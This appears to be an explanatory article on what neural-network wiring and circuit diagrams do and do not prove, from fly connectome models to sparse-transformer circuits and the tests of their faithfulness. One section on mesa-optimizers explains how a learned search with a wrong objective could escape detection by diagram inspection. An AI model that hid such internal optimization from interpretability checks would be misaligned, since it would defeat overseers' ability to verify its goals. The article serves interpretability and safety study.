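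The primate prefrontal cortex contains many neurons with mixed selectivity, so a network that closely resembled it would too. Resembling a brain therefore doesn't imply that each neuron has one role. The same network could still contain specialised modules like those in *Growing Brains*, because these depend on neurons having similar profiles across tasks, which doesn't require each neuron to have a single role.

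*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* tests the effect of position on a larger scale, using units that represent whole brain regions. The networks predicted brain-scan data not used to build them only when their units had spatial positions that matched the real arrangement of the regions. During training, the networks first developed a structure that followed the geometry, then lost part of it as they learned the task.

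### Predicting single neurons from a fly's wiring

The strongest evidence that wiring can reveal what individual neurons do comes from the fruit fly. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The model uses the connectome for which neurons connect and by how many synapses, and other data for whether each connection excites or inhibits its target.

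Neurons of the same type shared their remaining properties, such as how quickly they react, so the model had only 734 numbers to adjust. The researchers trained the model to estimate motion in video clips by adjusting these numbers. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, so they could test the model against recordings from 26 earlier studies.

They trained 50 models and focused on the 10 that did best at the motion task. Biologists know whether 32 cell types respond more strongly to brightening or darkening light. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the fly's T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges and its T5 cells detect the motion of dark ones.

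The researchers then removed parts of this information and found that the model needed both training on the task and the wiring between individual neurons to predict well. With the full connectome but random rather than trained values for the 734 numbers, it still predicted preferences for light or dark but did poorly on motion. When it was trained on the task but given only which cell types connect, it predicted activity poorly.

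A motion detector needs inputs from several points in the visual field, arranged asymmetrically, but this wiring pattern is not enough to identify one. The researchers estimated that 19 cell types have such inputs, and the models predicted motion selectivity in only 12 of them.

The same connectome and training also produced contradictory predictions about T4c cells, which respond to upward motion in a real fly. The cells responded to upward motion in some of the 50 models, responded to downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in a third group. In the correct models, a T4c cell receives excitation from the centre of its field and delayed inhibition from above. A bright edge moving upward reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downward triggers the inhibition early enough to cancel the excitation.

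Mi4 and Mi9, two types of neuron that inhibit T4c, determine which direction of motion it prefers. In the models whose T4c cells preferred downward motion, Mi4 and Mi9 had swapped their preferences for light and dark. The correct group had the lowest average error on the motion task, 5.297, but the downward group was only 0.4% worse, at 5.316. Task performance therefore helps identify the right model, but only by a small margin. Measuring the direction that real T4c cells prefer clearly distinguishes the groups, and also rules out the models with the wrong properties for Mi4 and Mi9.

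Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, study this ambiguity theoretically by training a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" that has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. The shared wiring often does not determine how networks that perform a specific task behave over time. In a talk listed by World Wide, Beiran says that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity.

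The two results are compatible because Lappalainen and colleagues had more than a bare wiring map. They also knew the signs of the connections, counted the synapses and assumed that neurons of one type behave alike. The properties that biologists don't know correspond roughly to the biases and activation functions missing from a drawing of an artificial network. Someone who has the artificial network itself can look them up, so Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result limits only what one can infer from the drawing.

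Lappalainen and colleagues also tested whether sparse wiring makes such predictions easier. They trained artificial networks to classify handwritten digits, then built copies with the same connections but unknown strengths, and trained the copies on the same task. The median correlation between the responses of neurons in the original and the copy was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. If the copies also started with rough estimates of the connection strengths, the median correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity.

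This is a point in favour of sparse diagrams, because we can infer more about a neuron's activity from which edges exist when there are few of them. But it doesn't show that the neuron has one meaning, because a copy could predict a polysemantic neuron perfectly by reproducing its response to each of its features.

Other researchers infer function directly from wiring. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, analysed the connections of six cell types in the fly and predicted that they detect the orientation of what the fly sees, which still needs testing. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models activity across the fly's brain and finds that it breaks down into small, independent groups of neurons, although short paths connect almost any two neurons in the map. Stimulating one group in the model has little effect outside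 it, but only experiments that disturb real neurons can show whether this is true of the fly.

According to *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a modelling study of the fruit fly larva, the number and strength of connections govern the brain's gross response, while the exact wiring governs the routing of inputs and the patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory. Two diagrams in which each neuron has the same number and thickness of edges could therefore imply a similar overall response but different routes for the same input.

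## What a drawn connection and a missing connection each prove

In a diagram of an artificial network, a thick line is weak evidence of influence. A missing line can prove that there is no influence, but only under conditions that many diagrams don't meet. People tend to read a thick line as a strong influence and a missing line as none, so they can misread the diagram even when they can look up every weight in the network.

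### Weight, contribution and effect

A connection's weight is a fixed number. Its contribution is that weight times the activation of the neuron where the connection starts, so the contribution changes with the input. A neuron's effect is the change in the network's output when someone changes that neuron's activation.

Suppose neurons P and Q both connect to neuron R. P has an activation of 0.01 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 0.02 to R's total. Q has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 0.5. If line thickness is proportional to weight, P's line is 20 times as thick as Q's, even though Q contributes 25 times as much to R's total.

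If R is a ReLU neuron whose total stays below zero, as it would with a bias of −3, neither P nor Q affects its activation. With a bias of 0, R's activation is 0.52. Removing Q lowers it to 0.02, and removing P instead lowers it to 0.5.

The weight measures how much R's total changes when a source's activation rises by 1, which is 2 for P and 0.1 for Q. But if P's activation never exceeds 0.01 on real data, it never rises by 1. And if Q's activation is 5 on every input, Q's large contribution acts like an extra bias and carries no information about the input.

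### Paths that cancel

A connection can contribute a lot on every input while its source has no effect on the output. Take a network with two inputs, A and B, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(A), output = h₁ − h₂

The diagram shows two paths from A to the output and one from B. If each input is always 0 or 1, there are four possible input combinations.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
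|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The output always equals B, so A has no effect. Removing connections one at a time wouldn't reveal this, because removing any of the five changes the output. Without the line from A to h₂, for example, the output becomes A + B. The cancellation can also fail when A is negative. If A is −1 and B is 1, the output is 0 instead of 1.

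Some cancellations hold for every input. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) describe "zero groups", sets of neurons that cancel one another through their outgoing weights. Two neurons that both compute ReLU(A), with outgoing weights of 7 and −7, form such a group. Their outgoing connections could be the thickest lines in that layer of the diagram, even though together they never change the output.

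A penalty on weights discourages this waste. Under L1 regularization, the pair adds 16 to the penalty (two incoming weights of 1 and two outgoing weights of 7) without reducing the error. The network with inputs A and B has five weights of size 1, but ReLU(B) alone would give the same outputs with two. Theiss and colleagues establish conditions under which choosing the smallest weights for a given function determines how strongly the hidden layer represents each feature, in line with that feature's contribution to the function. A penalized network should therefore contain few useless cancellations, if training finds the solution with the lower penalty.

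Large contributions also cancel in trained language models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and used an auxiliary model to re-express its hidden neurons as 4,096 features. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive incoming weights come from the position in the text, which suggests that the feature depends on position.

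But position reaches the feature by two routes, one direct and one through attention. When one route's contribution rises by 1, the other's falls by about 0.99 on average, so their sum is roughly constant. That sum never supplies more than about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. The feature actually detects surrounding code through attention, and negative weights from other whitespace characters stop it from responding to those characters.

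### One function, many thicknesses

Even without any cancellation, the thickness of a line can be partly arbitrary. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c:

ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z)

Multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, the neuron with inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 1 has an activation of 0.5. With an outgoing weight of 4, it contributes 2 to the next neuron. If c is 10, the incoming weights become 5 and −10, the bias becomes 10, and the activation becomes 5. The outgoing weight becomes 0.4, so the contribution is still 2.

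The diagram changes, however. Suppose the largest weight elsewhere in the incoming layer is 2. Before the change, that weight has the thickest line, and the neuron's weight of −1 has a line half as thick. Afterwards, the neuron's line is the thickest, and the line for the weight of 2 is a fifth as thick. Liu and colleagues draw thickness relative to the layer's largest weight, which would hide the change only if every neuron in the layer had the same c.

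*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that this freedom also causes a standard method for estimating a network's uncertainty to give different answers for networks with identical predictions. Pal and Rai solve this by first converting each network to a standard version with a fixed balance between incoming and outgoing weights. One could do the same before drawing a diagram, but the choice of balance would still be a convention.

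A penalty on weights narrows the freedom because it is smaller for some versions than for others. In the example, the incoming weights and bias have a total size of 2.5 and the outgoing weight has a size of 4, so the L1 penalty is 6.5. With c = 10 it is 25.4. It is smallest at c ≈ 1.26, where the incoming and outgoing sides each total about 3.16. A penalty on squared weights would be smallest at c ≈ 1.63 instead, so the thickness of the drawn connections depends partly on the choice of penalty. If the penalty also multiplies each weight by the length of its connection, the balance depends on the neurons' positions.

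The symmetry isn't exact for SiLU, the activation function in Liu and colleagues' formula and crescent networks. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that smooth functions of this kind allow no rescaling except by 1. At one input point, a neuron in the crescent network has a total of 0.71 and an activation of about 0.48. Doubling the total gives an activation of about 1.14, and half of that is 0.57, not 0.48. For large positive totals, SiLU is almost the same as ReLU, so rescaling changes the function very little there.

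Other parts of a network allow different changes:

- If the activation function is tanh, one can reverse the sign of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias. Blue lines become red and red lines become blue, but the function is the same.
- If a ReLU neuron is never active on the inputs that the network receives, its outgoing weights can have any value.
- An attention head compares tokens using the product of two weight matrices, so one can mix the channels between the matrices without changing the result.

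Mixing channels usually creates more nonzero weights, so a limit on their number, like the one Gao and colleagues use, restricts this freedom too.

### Connections that exist only because features share neurons

When researchers know which features a network's neurons carry, they can redraw the network with one node per feature. They calculate a "virtual weight" between two features by adding up all the routes between them through the neurons. According to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), many of these are interference weights, which exist only because the features share neurons.

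In the code that stores six features in four neurons, for example, feature {1,2} reaches its own output through two neurons, so its virtual weight to that output is 2. Its virtual weight to the output for {1,3} is 1, because the two features share neuron 1. The task doesn't require this second connection, and a bias of −1 removes its effect when {1,2} is the only feature present. A diagram of the features that showed weight as line thickness would contain 24 of these unneeded lines, each half as thick as the 6 that the task requires.

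The neuron-level diagram doesn't separate the two kinds of connection either. The line from neuron 1 to the output for {1,2} carries both the signal that this output needs and unwanted signals from {1,3} and {1,4}.

Olah and colleagues trained two small models to pass 100 rare features through 20 hidden dimensions, starting from different random weights. The connections needed for the task were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model didn't predict those in the other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the needed weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off on line thickness could separate them. Olah and colleagues propose measuring how much removing a weight changes the error, but doing this for every weight in a large model takes too much computation. They describe these results as preliminary and ask readers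 to have low confidence in them.

Turner and colleagues then found an interference weight in a trained transformer. Their model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Its effect is about a thousand times smaller than the strongest effects from "IN", because other paths outweigh it.

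The median size of the direct weights from "IN" is about a third of the largest, but their median effect on the output is 10,000 times smaller than the largest. A typical line would be easy to see in a diagram where thickness is based on weight, but invisible if thickness were based on effect.

Some large weights are informative. The largest ones from a feature for Chinese text lead to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights improve the predictions. Across the whole model, the weights with the largest effects are overwhelmingly helpful. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of virtual weights with the smallest effects, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), from a final training loss of about 3.33.

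The diagram is still crowded. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters, and nearly half of the virtual weights sampled improved the predictions on average. The researchers suspect that choosing better features would help more than finding a better way to remove weights.

### Can a single weight have a meaning?

A network trained to use few weights may have less interference, so its remaining connections may be easier to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this in July 2026 and found the best evidence so far for interpreting individual connections.

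The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then read the most affected passages and wrote a short Python function describing where the weight matters, for example "the current word is import or from". The researchers tested each description in two ways. Recovery measures how much of the damage disappears when they restore the weight only where the description applies, and inverse measures how much disappears when they restore it everywhere else instead.

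Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring the weight only where the description applies leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, so recovery is 90%. Restoring it only everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0009 above normal, so inverse is 10%. A description passes if recovery is at least 75% and inverse is at most 25%. A description that applied to every word would get perfect scores on both checks while explaining nothing, so the researchers also reject any description that applies to more than half of the text.

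The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The test in the last column is the strictest because it requires a reliably high average score across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
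| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the fairest comparison is between 9.6% and 1.5%. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same work, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. Both ranges are results for one new sample.

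The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing, but part of it may come from effect size. The dense models had hardly any weights with a large effect, and tiny effects are hard to distinguish from measurement noise. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

Most of the nonzero weights failed even in the best model. Some probably failed because the descriptions were too limited. One weight in the string-closing circuit matters only inside an open string, and the current word alone doesn't show whether a string is open. The weight scored −0.98 (1 is perfect) when the description could use only that word, and 0.83 when it could also use the eight words or symbols before it. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models.

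Looking at single weights can also correct a neuron's label. A neuron in the sparse story model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its incoming weights respond to those verbs, but others suppress it after verbs of thought, such as "believed", or at commas and full stops. The neuron has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and the researchers analysed the 20 with the largest effects. The other 66, about three quarters of the lines into this neuron, made no detectable difference when removed one at a time.

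Those lines could still matter together. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of 1 and two active inputs that each contribute −1. Its total is −1, so its activation is 0. Removing either input alone raises the total to 0, which leaves the activation at 0, but removing both raises the activation to 1. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that their descriptions indicate when a weight matters, not what it computes.

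### When a missing line proves independence

If no path of nonzero weights leads from an input x to an output y, then x cannot affect y. The proof goes layer by layer. A neuron in the first hidden layer with no edge from x has an activation that doesn't depend on x. In the next layer, a neuron with no path from x receives edges only from neurons whose activations don't depend on x, so its own activation doesn't either. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to y.

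The proof needs no labels and works for every bias and activation function, as long as each neuron's activation depends only on its own incoming edges. But it works only if every path from one neuron to the other is missing. Even without an edge from A to B, A can affect B through C if A has an edge to C and C has an edge to B.

The weights must also be exactly zero, but the faint lines in Liu and colleagues' diagram of two independent formulas stand for small, nonzero weights. Such weights can still matter. A weight of 0.01 into a ReLU neuron, followed by a weight of 100 out of it, passes on a positive signal at full strength. A thousand neurons with an activation of 1, each connected to the same neuron by a weight of 0.005, together add 5 to its input.

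A calculation can show whether the faint lines are negligible. It multiplies the absolute weights along each path from x to y, then adds the products. Because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, y changes by at most this sum when x changes by 1. A sum of 0.001 would show that x is almost irrelevant to y. For SiLU the limit is slightly higher, because each neuron on a path multiplies that path's product by about 1.1. One could also set the faint weights to zero and check whether the outputs stay the same.

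Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers have weights of exactly zero, but transformers can also link neurons in other ways. A normalisation layer rescales all the channels by a number calculated from all of them. A common version divides each channel by the square root of the average squared activation. If two channels have activations of 3 and 4, the divisor is about 3.54, and the first channel becomes 0.85. If the second channel drops to 0, the divisor falls to about 2.12, and the first channel becomes 1.41. The second channel has changed the first without any weight between them, and pruned circuits can use this effect. Turner and colleagues left normalisation out of their transformer, so each path in it is a fixed product of matrices.

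Limiting how many neurons can be active creates similar links. Gao and colleagues let at most a quarter of neurons stay active, so among four neurons with activations of 5, 3, 2 and 1, only the first would stay active. If its activation fell to 2.5, the second would stay active instead, even though no edge connects the two. Attention also links tokens in this way, because their shares of attention must add up to 1.

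Finally, a line can be missing because the researchers chose not to draw it. Liu and colleagues' diagram of a transformer shows only the last block and leaves out how its attention depends on earlier blocks. In a circuit diagram such as the one for closing strings, a missing line may stand for a nonzero weight that the researchers judged unnecessary for the task. A missing line proves independence only if the diagram shows the complete network, so readers of a partial diagram have to check the actual weights.

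### Does the absence of a search module show that no search was learned?

People could try to use a sparse diagram to rule out the danger that a trained network is itself an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer.

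The danger is that an agent may learn a different objective from the one used in training. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red might learn to reach red things. It would then ignore a blue door and go to a red object instead.

The argument from a diagram would go as follows:

1. If the network had learned to search, its diagram would contain a visible search module.
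2. The diagram contains no such module.
3. Therefore the network has not learned to search.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is false. The definition doesn't require the search to have its own part of the network. Hubinger and colleagues warn against this misunderstanding and explain that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself when it carries out an optimization process, not a subsystem inside it. The neurons that carry out the search could be spread across the diagram and take part in other computations too.

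The steps of a search can also look ordinary in a wiring diagram. A search has to compare the scores of different options, and one neuron can do this for two scores a and b, because b + ReLU(a − b) equals the larger score. The neuron has one positive and one negative incoming line, like a neuron that compares the brightness of two pixels. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so its diagram would look the same whether it evaluated one option or a hundred in turn.

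Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to keep it there. Looking inside a network is therefore the right way to tell whether it is an optimizer, but the shape of the wiring isn't enough. One also has to work out what the neurons compute together.

Missing connections can still rule out particular searches. If a network that moves through a maze has no path of nonzero weights from the goal's position to its choice of move, and nothing else links the two, it cannot be choosing moves by searching for a route to wherever the goal is. But it could be searching for something else, such as the nearest red object.

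## When a circuit diagram counts as causal evidence

A wiring diagram shows which neurons can influence each other, but not which of these influences produce a particular behaviour. To find out, researchers change part of the running network and see how the output changes. For example, if a model stops writing "she" when researchers set a neuron's activation to zero, that neuron was one of the causes.

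A circuit diagram makes a causal claim if it implies what the network will output after an intervention on its nodes' activations, because an experiment can then prove it wrong. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) write one such intervention as do(S ← 0), which forces the activations of all nodes in the set S to zero. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) offer a general theory of these causal claims and describe the goal as finding understandable algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a network's details.

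### Sufficient, necessary and faithful circuits

A circuit is sufficient for a task if the network still performs the task when researchers ablate everything else. It is necessary if ablating only the circuit ruins performance. It is faithful to the degree that its behavior matches the full network's, including the network's mistakes.

A circuit can be sufficient for an output without being necessary, for example when two neurons carry the same answer and the output needs only one of them. If the output needs both neurons, each is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

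Removing any large set of nodes tends to harm a network, so a test of necessity needs a control. Li and Subramani ablate a random set of the same size as the circuit and subtract the damage this does from the damage done by ablating the circuit. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% without the random nodes and to 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 30)/90, or about 0.56.

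A circuit may be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani searched for circuits in five ordinary language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. When the nodes were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a different search method, the gap was 5.4 points. Many of these components seem to be necessary for every task.

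Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples and kept the neurons that appeared in at least half of the circuits. These shared neurons typically made up about 4% of an example's circuit, compared with 78% or 89% for circuits made of larger components, depending on the search method. A neuron diagram based on one example may therefore be a poor guide to the task as a whole.

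### What to put in place of an activation

When researchers ablate a node, they have to replace its activation with another number, because later neurons still need an input from that node. Suppose a node has an activation of 10 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, and the next neuron computes ReLU(x − 4). That neuron normally outputs 6 or 0. If researchers set the node to zero, the neuron always outputs 0. If they set it to its mean, 5, the neuron always outputs 1, which it never does in the unaltered network. If they use the node's activation on a randomly chosen input, the neuron still outputs 6 or 0, but its output no longer depends on the current input.

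A node whose activation is always 5 acts like an extra bias, so setting it to zero can make it look important. Replacing its activation with its mean or with its value on another input has no effect, because both are also 5.

| Method | What replaces the activation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | A constant node can look important, and 0 may be a value the node never takes |
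| Mean ablation | The node's average over a dataset | The average may never occur, and the variation that later neurons rely on disappears |
| Activation patching | The node's activation on a paired input | The test misses whatever the two inputs have in common |
| Causal scrubbing | Its activation on a random input that should be equivalent, or on any input if the node shouldn't matter | The test can't separate features that always occur together |

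Gao and colleagues encountered the problem with activation patching in a task that requires tracking whether a variable is a set or a string. The two code snippets in each pair used the same variable name and differed only in the variable's type. Swapping activations between them therefore did not affect the part of the circuit that copies the name, even though the model needs that part.

The ablation method also affects how faithful a circuit appears. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines a well-known circuit for indirect object identification. In this task, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. The circuit's score changed when the researchers ablated edges instead of nodes. It was also lower when they replaced activations with those from random inputs instead of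 mean activations, although this difference was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a stricter test that makes every swap of activations the explanation allows. One of its examples is a network that receives three numbers and checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the two answers, and node C is irrelevant.

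If this is right, A's activation on 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on 8, because both numbers are greater than 3. C's activation on any input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once, working backwards from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Versions of the explanation recovered between 72% and 88% of the performance, with the most detailed version scoring lowest. Another test concerned induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. A simple, widely used account of how attention heads do this recovered only 35%, but several additions raised the score to 86%.

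Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is right. If every photograph of a dog in a dataset also contains grass, an explanation that mistakes a grass detector for a dog detector would pass. An explanation can also score too well if it leaves out a part of the network that works against the task. One of the researchers later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model.

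### How Gao and colleagues tested their circuits

To extract a circuit, Gao and colleagues add a switch, called a mask, to every node in a trained sparse transformer and leave the network's weights unchanged. Each mask has one trainable number. If the number is above zero, the node works normally. Otherwise, the node's activation stays fixed at its mean over the training data. The algorithm adjusts these numbers to reduce the error on one task plus a penalty for each node left on. Because an on-or-off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

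The algorithm then looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means the correct answer typically gets a probability of about 86%. On average across 20 small programming tasks, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with the same general prediction loss. The pruned models were often over- or underconfident, so Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted their final outputs, though they say it's unclear whether this is justified in general.

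They also tested necessity by ablating only the circuit, and performance fell severely. The circuits contain a tiny fraction of the nodes, so a general loss of capacity probably doesn't explain the drop, but ruling it out would require a random control like Li and Subramani's.

Some of their checks cover the whole training distribution. In the circuit that closes strings, for example, one attention channel appeared to have the same value whatever the input. Fixing it at a constant on all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant accounts for most, but not all, of the channel's effect on the loss.

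Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Activations that should mean the same thing are interchangeable on some tasks but not on others. Replacing the supposedly irrelevant nodes with their activations on random inputs also hurt the circuits' performance much more than replacing them with their mean activations.

They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance far more often than they help, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This is plausible for a set of nodes chosen in advance, but the pruning algorithm searches for the sets that perform best after ablation, so it can find the rare ones where the unusual activations help.

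### A circuit that predicted the whole model's mistakes

The circuit for nested lists passed a test that involved no ablation. It closes a flat list with one bracket and a nested one with two. Gao and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a channel in an attention head in layer 2.
2. The head pays nearly equal attention to all the text so far, so it averages this signal and writes the result to channel 1249 of the residual stream.
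3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model closes the list with two brackets.

Averaging makes a long nested list look like a short flat one. Stray brackets should also cause errors in the circuit. The table uses invented numbers, with a signal of 1 for each opening bracket and a threshold of 0.06.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted close | Correct close |
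|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket | One bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | One bracket | Two brackets |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 25 | 0.12 | Two brackets | One bracket |

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of trap. A comment containing unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Long nested lists made even the unpruned model close them with only one bracket, and the error varied with the strength of channel 1249.

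This is stronger evidence than a good score after pruning. The researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes that few people would otherwise have expected, and the complete network made them. The failure on long lists supports the claim that the model takes an average, but dense models of similar ability also failed, so it doesn't establish that these particular channels compute the average. The link to channel 1249 is more specific, but it is a correlation. Raising that channel's activation on a long list and checking whether the model recovers would directly test whether the link is causal.

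Gao and colleagues also simplified the diagram by hand. An attention layer after the first head also writes to channel 1249, apparently to amplify the same signal. They removed this layer's contribution and rescaled the earlier signal to compensate. To test this, they replaced the later contribution with a rescaled copy of the earlier one on the training data. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so the copy accounts for a little over 80% of the later contribution's effect on loss. They warn that using such rescaling freely can hide superposition.

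### Drori's replication

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment using two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. In the sparse models, between one weight in 500 and one in 64 was nonzero. On two tasks, these models had smaller circuits than a dense model, as in the original experiment. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did. The circuits also looked understandable, but Drori found four problems when checking whether they matched the original networks.

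The pruning algorithm found a circuit even for a nonsensical task. In the ordinary task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these answers right, while the ordinary task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

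The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few. In a network with 10,000 nodes, a search that can't change any weights can still choose among more than 10⁸⁷ sets of 30. Earlier studies found that masks alone can make networks with random weights perform well on image tasks. Choosing which nodes to keep is therefore a kind of training, and it can produce a computation that the original network didn't perform.

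Pruning could also remove important attention patterns. To choose a pronoun, the original model uses an attention head that focuses strongly on the name, but in the pruned circuit the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the channels it keeps are strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, so the average over all words mostly reflects the name. A diagram of this circuit would not show that the original head selects the name.

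Some nodes had a different meaning after pruning. In the pruned model, one node responded to whether a sentence was a question, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate this. Another detected the gender of the first person mentioned, but its final activation in the original model didn't depend on that person. The change in a third node is less serious, since its activation was positive for male names in the original model and negative for female names in the pruned one, so it may have distinguished male from female names in both models.

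Changes like these are possible because a node's activation depends on the nodes before it, and pruning holds most of those nodes fixed. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) describes an extreme case in GPT-2, an older dense model from OpenAI. Removing 30% of its neurons left all 26 attention heads in the circuit for indirect object identification in place, so a diagram of which heads remained would have looked intact. But the contributions of the heads that supply the correct name changed sign, and the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time.

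### Two rules that agree until they are tested

Drori's most informative test concerns what a circuit does on slightly different inputs. In a simplified version of indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules give the right answer on all of these:

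- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name.

In "when leo went to the shop, samuel urged", the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her". The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in such sentences, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule.

Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits with low enough loss. Many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability near 0 when both names had the same gender. These circuits had learned the wrong rule but still performed well on the sentences used for pruning. Two researchers running the same algorithm on the same network could therefore publish diagrams of opposite rules.

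The pruning data gave the algorithm no basis for selecting one rule over the other. Adding sentences with two male or two female names would probably have removed many of the bad circuits. But researchers can add such sentences only if they have already thought of the alternative rule, and a harder task may have many alternatives that nobody has considered.

### How normalisation helps a small circuit

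Normalisation layers can make a pruned circuit look better than it is. In the earlier normalisation example, two channels had activations of 3 and 4, and the layer divided the first by about 3.54 to give 0.85. Suppose the first channel supports the correct answer and ten nodes together supply its activation of 3.

Now suppose pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and most of the other channel's activity disappears. The two channels have activations of 0.3 and 0.1, and the divisor falls to about 0.22. The signal for the correct answer becomes 1.34, stronger than in the original network, even though nine of its ten sources are gone. With the original divisor, it would be only 0.08.

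Drori tested this by making the pruned model use the original divisors. The circuits became much larger at the same loss, which suggests that normalisation had been compensating for missing nodes. The circuits also gave better answers for two names of the same gender with the largest model tested this way, but worse ones with a smaller model, so fixing the divisors didn't solve the whole problem. Drori had tuned the settings only once for each model and task, so the difference between models might be due to luck.

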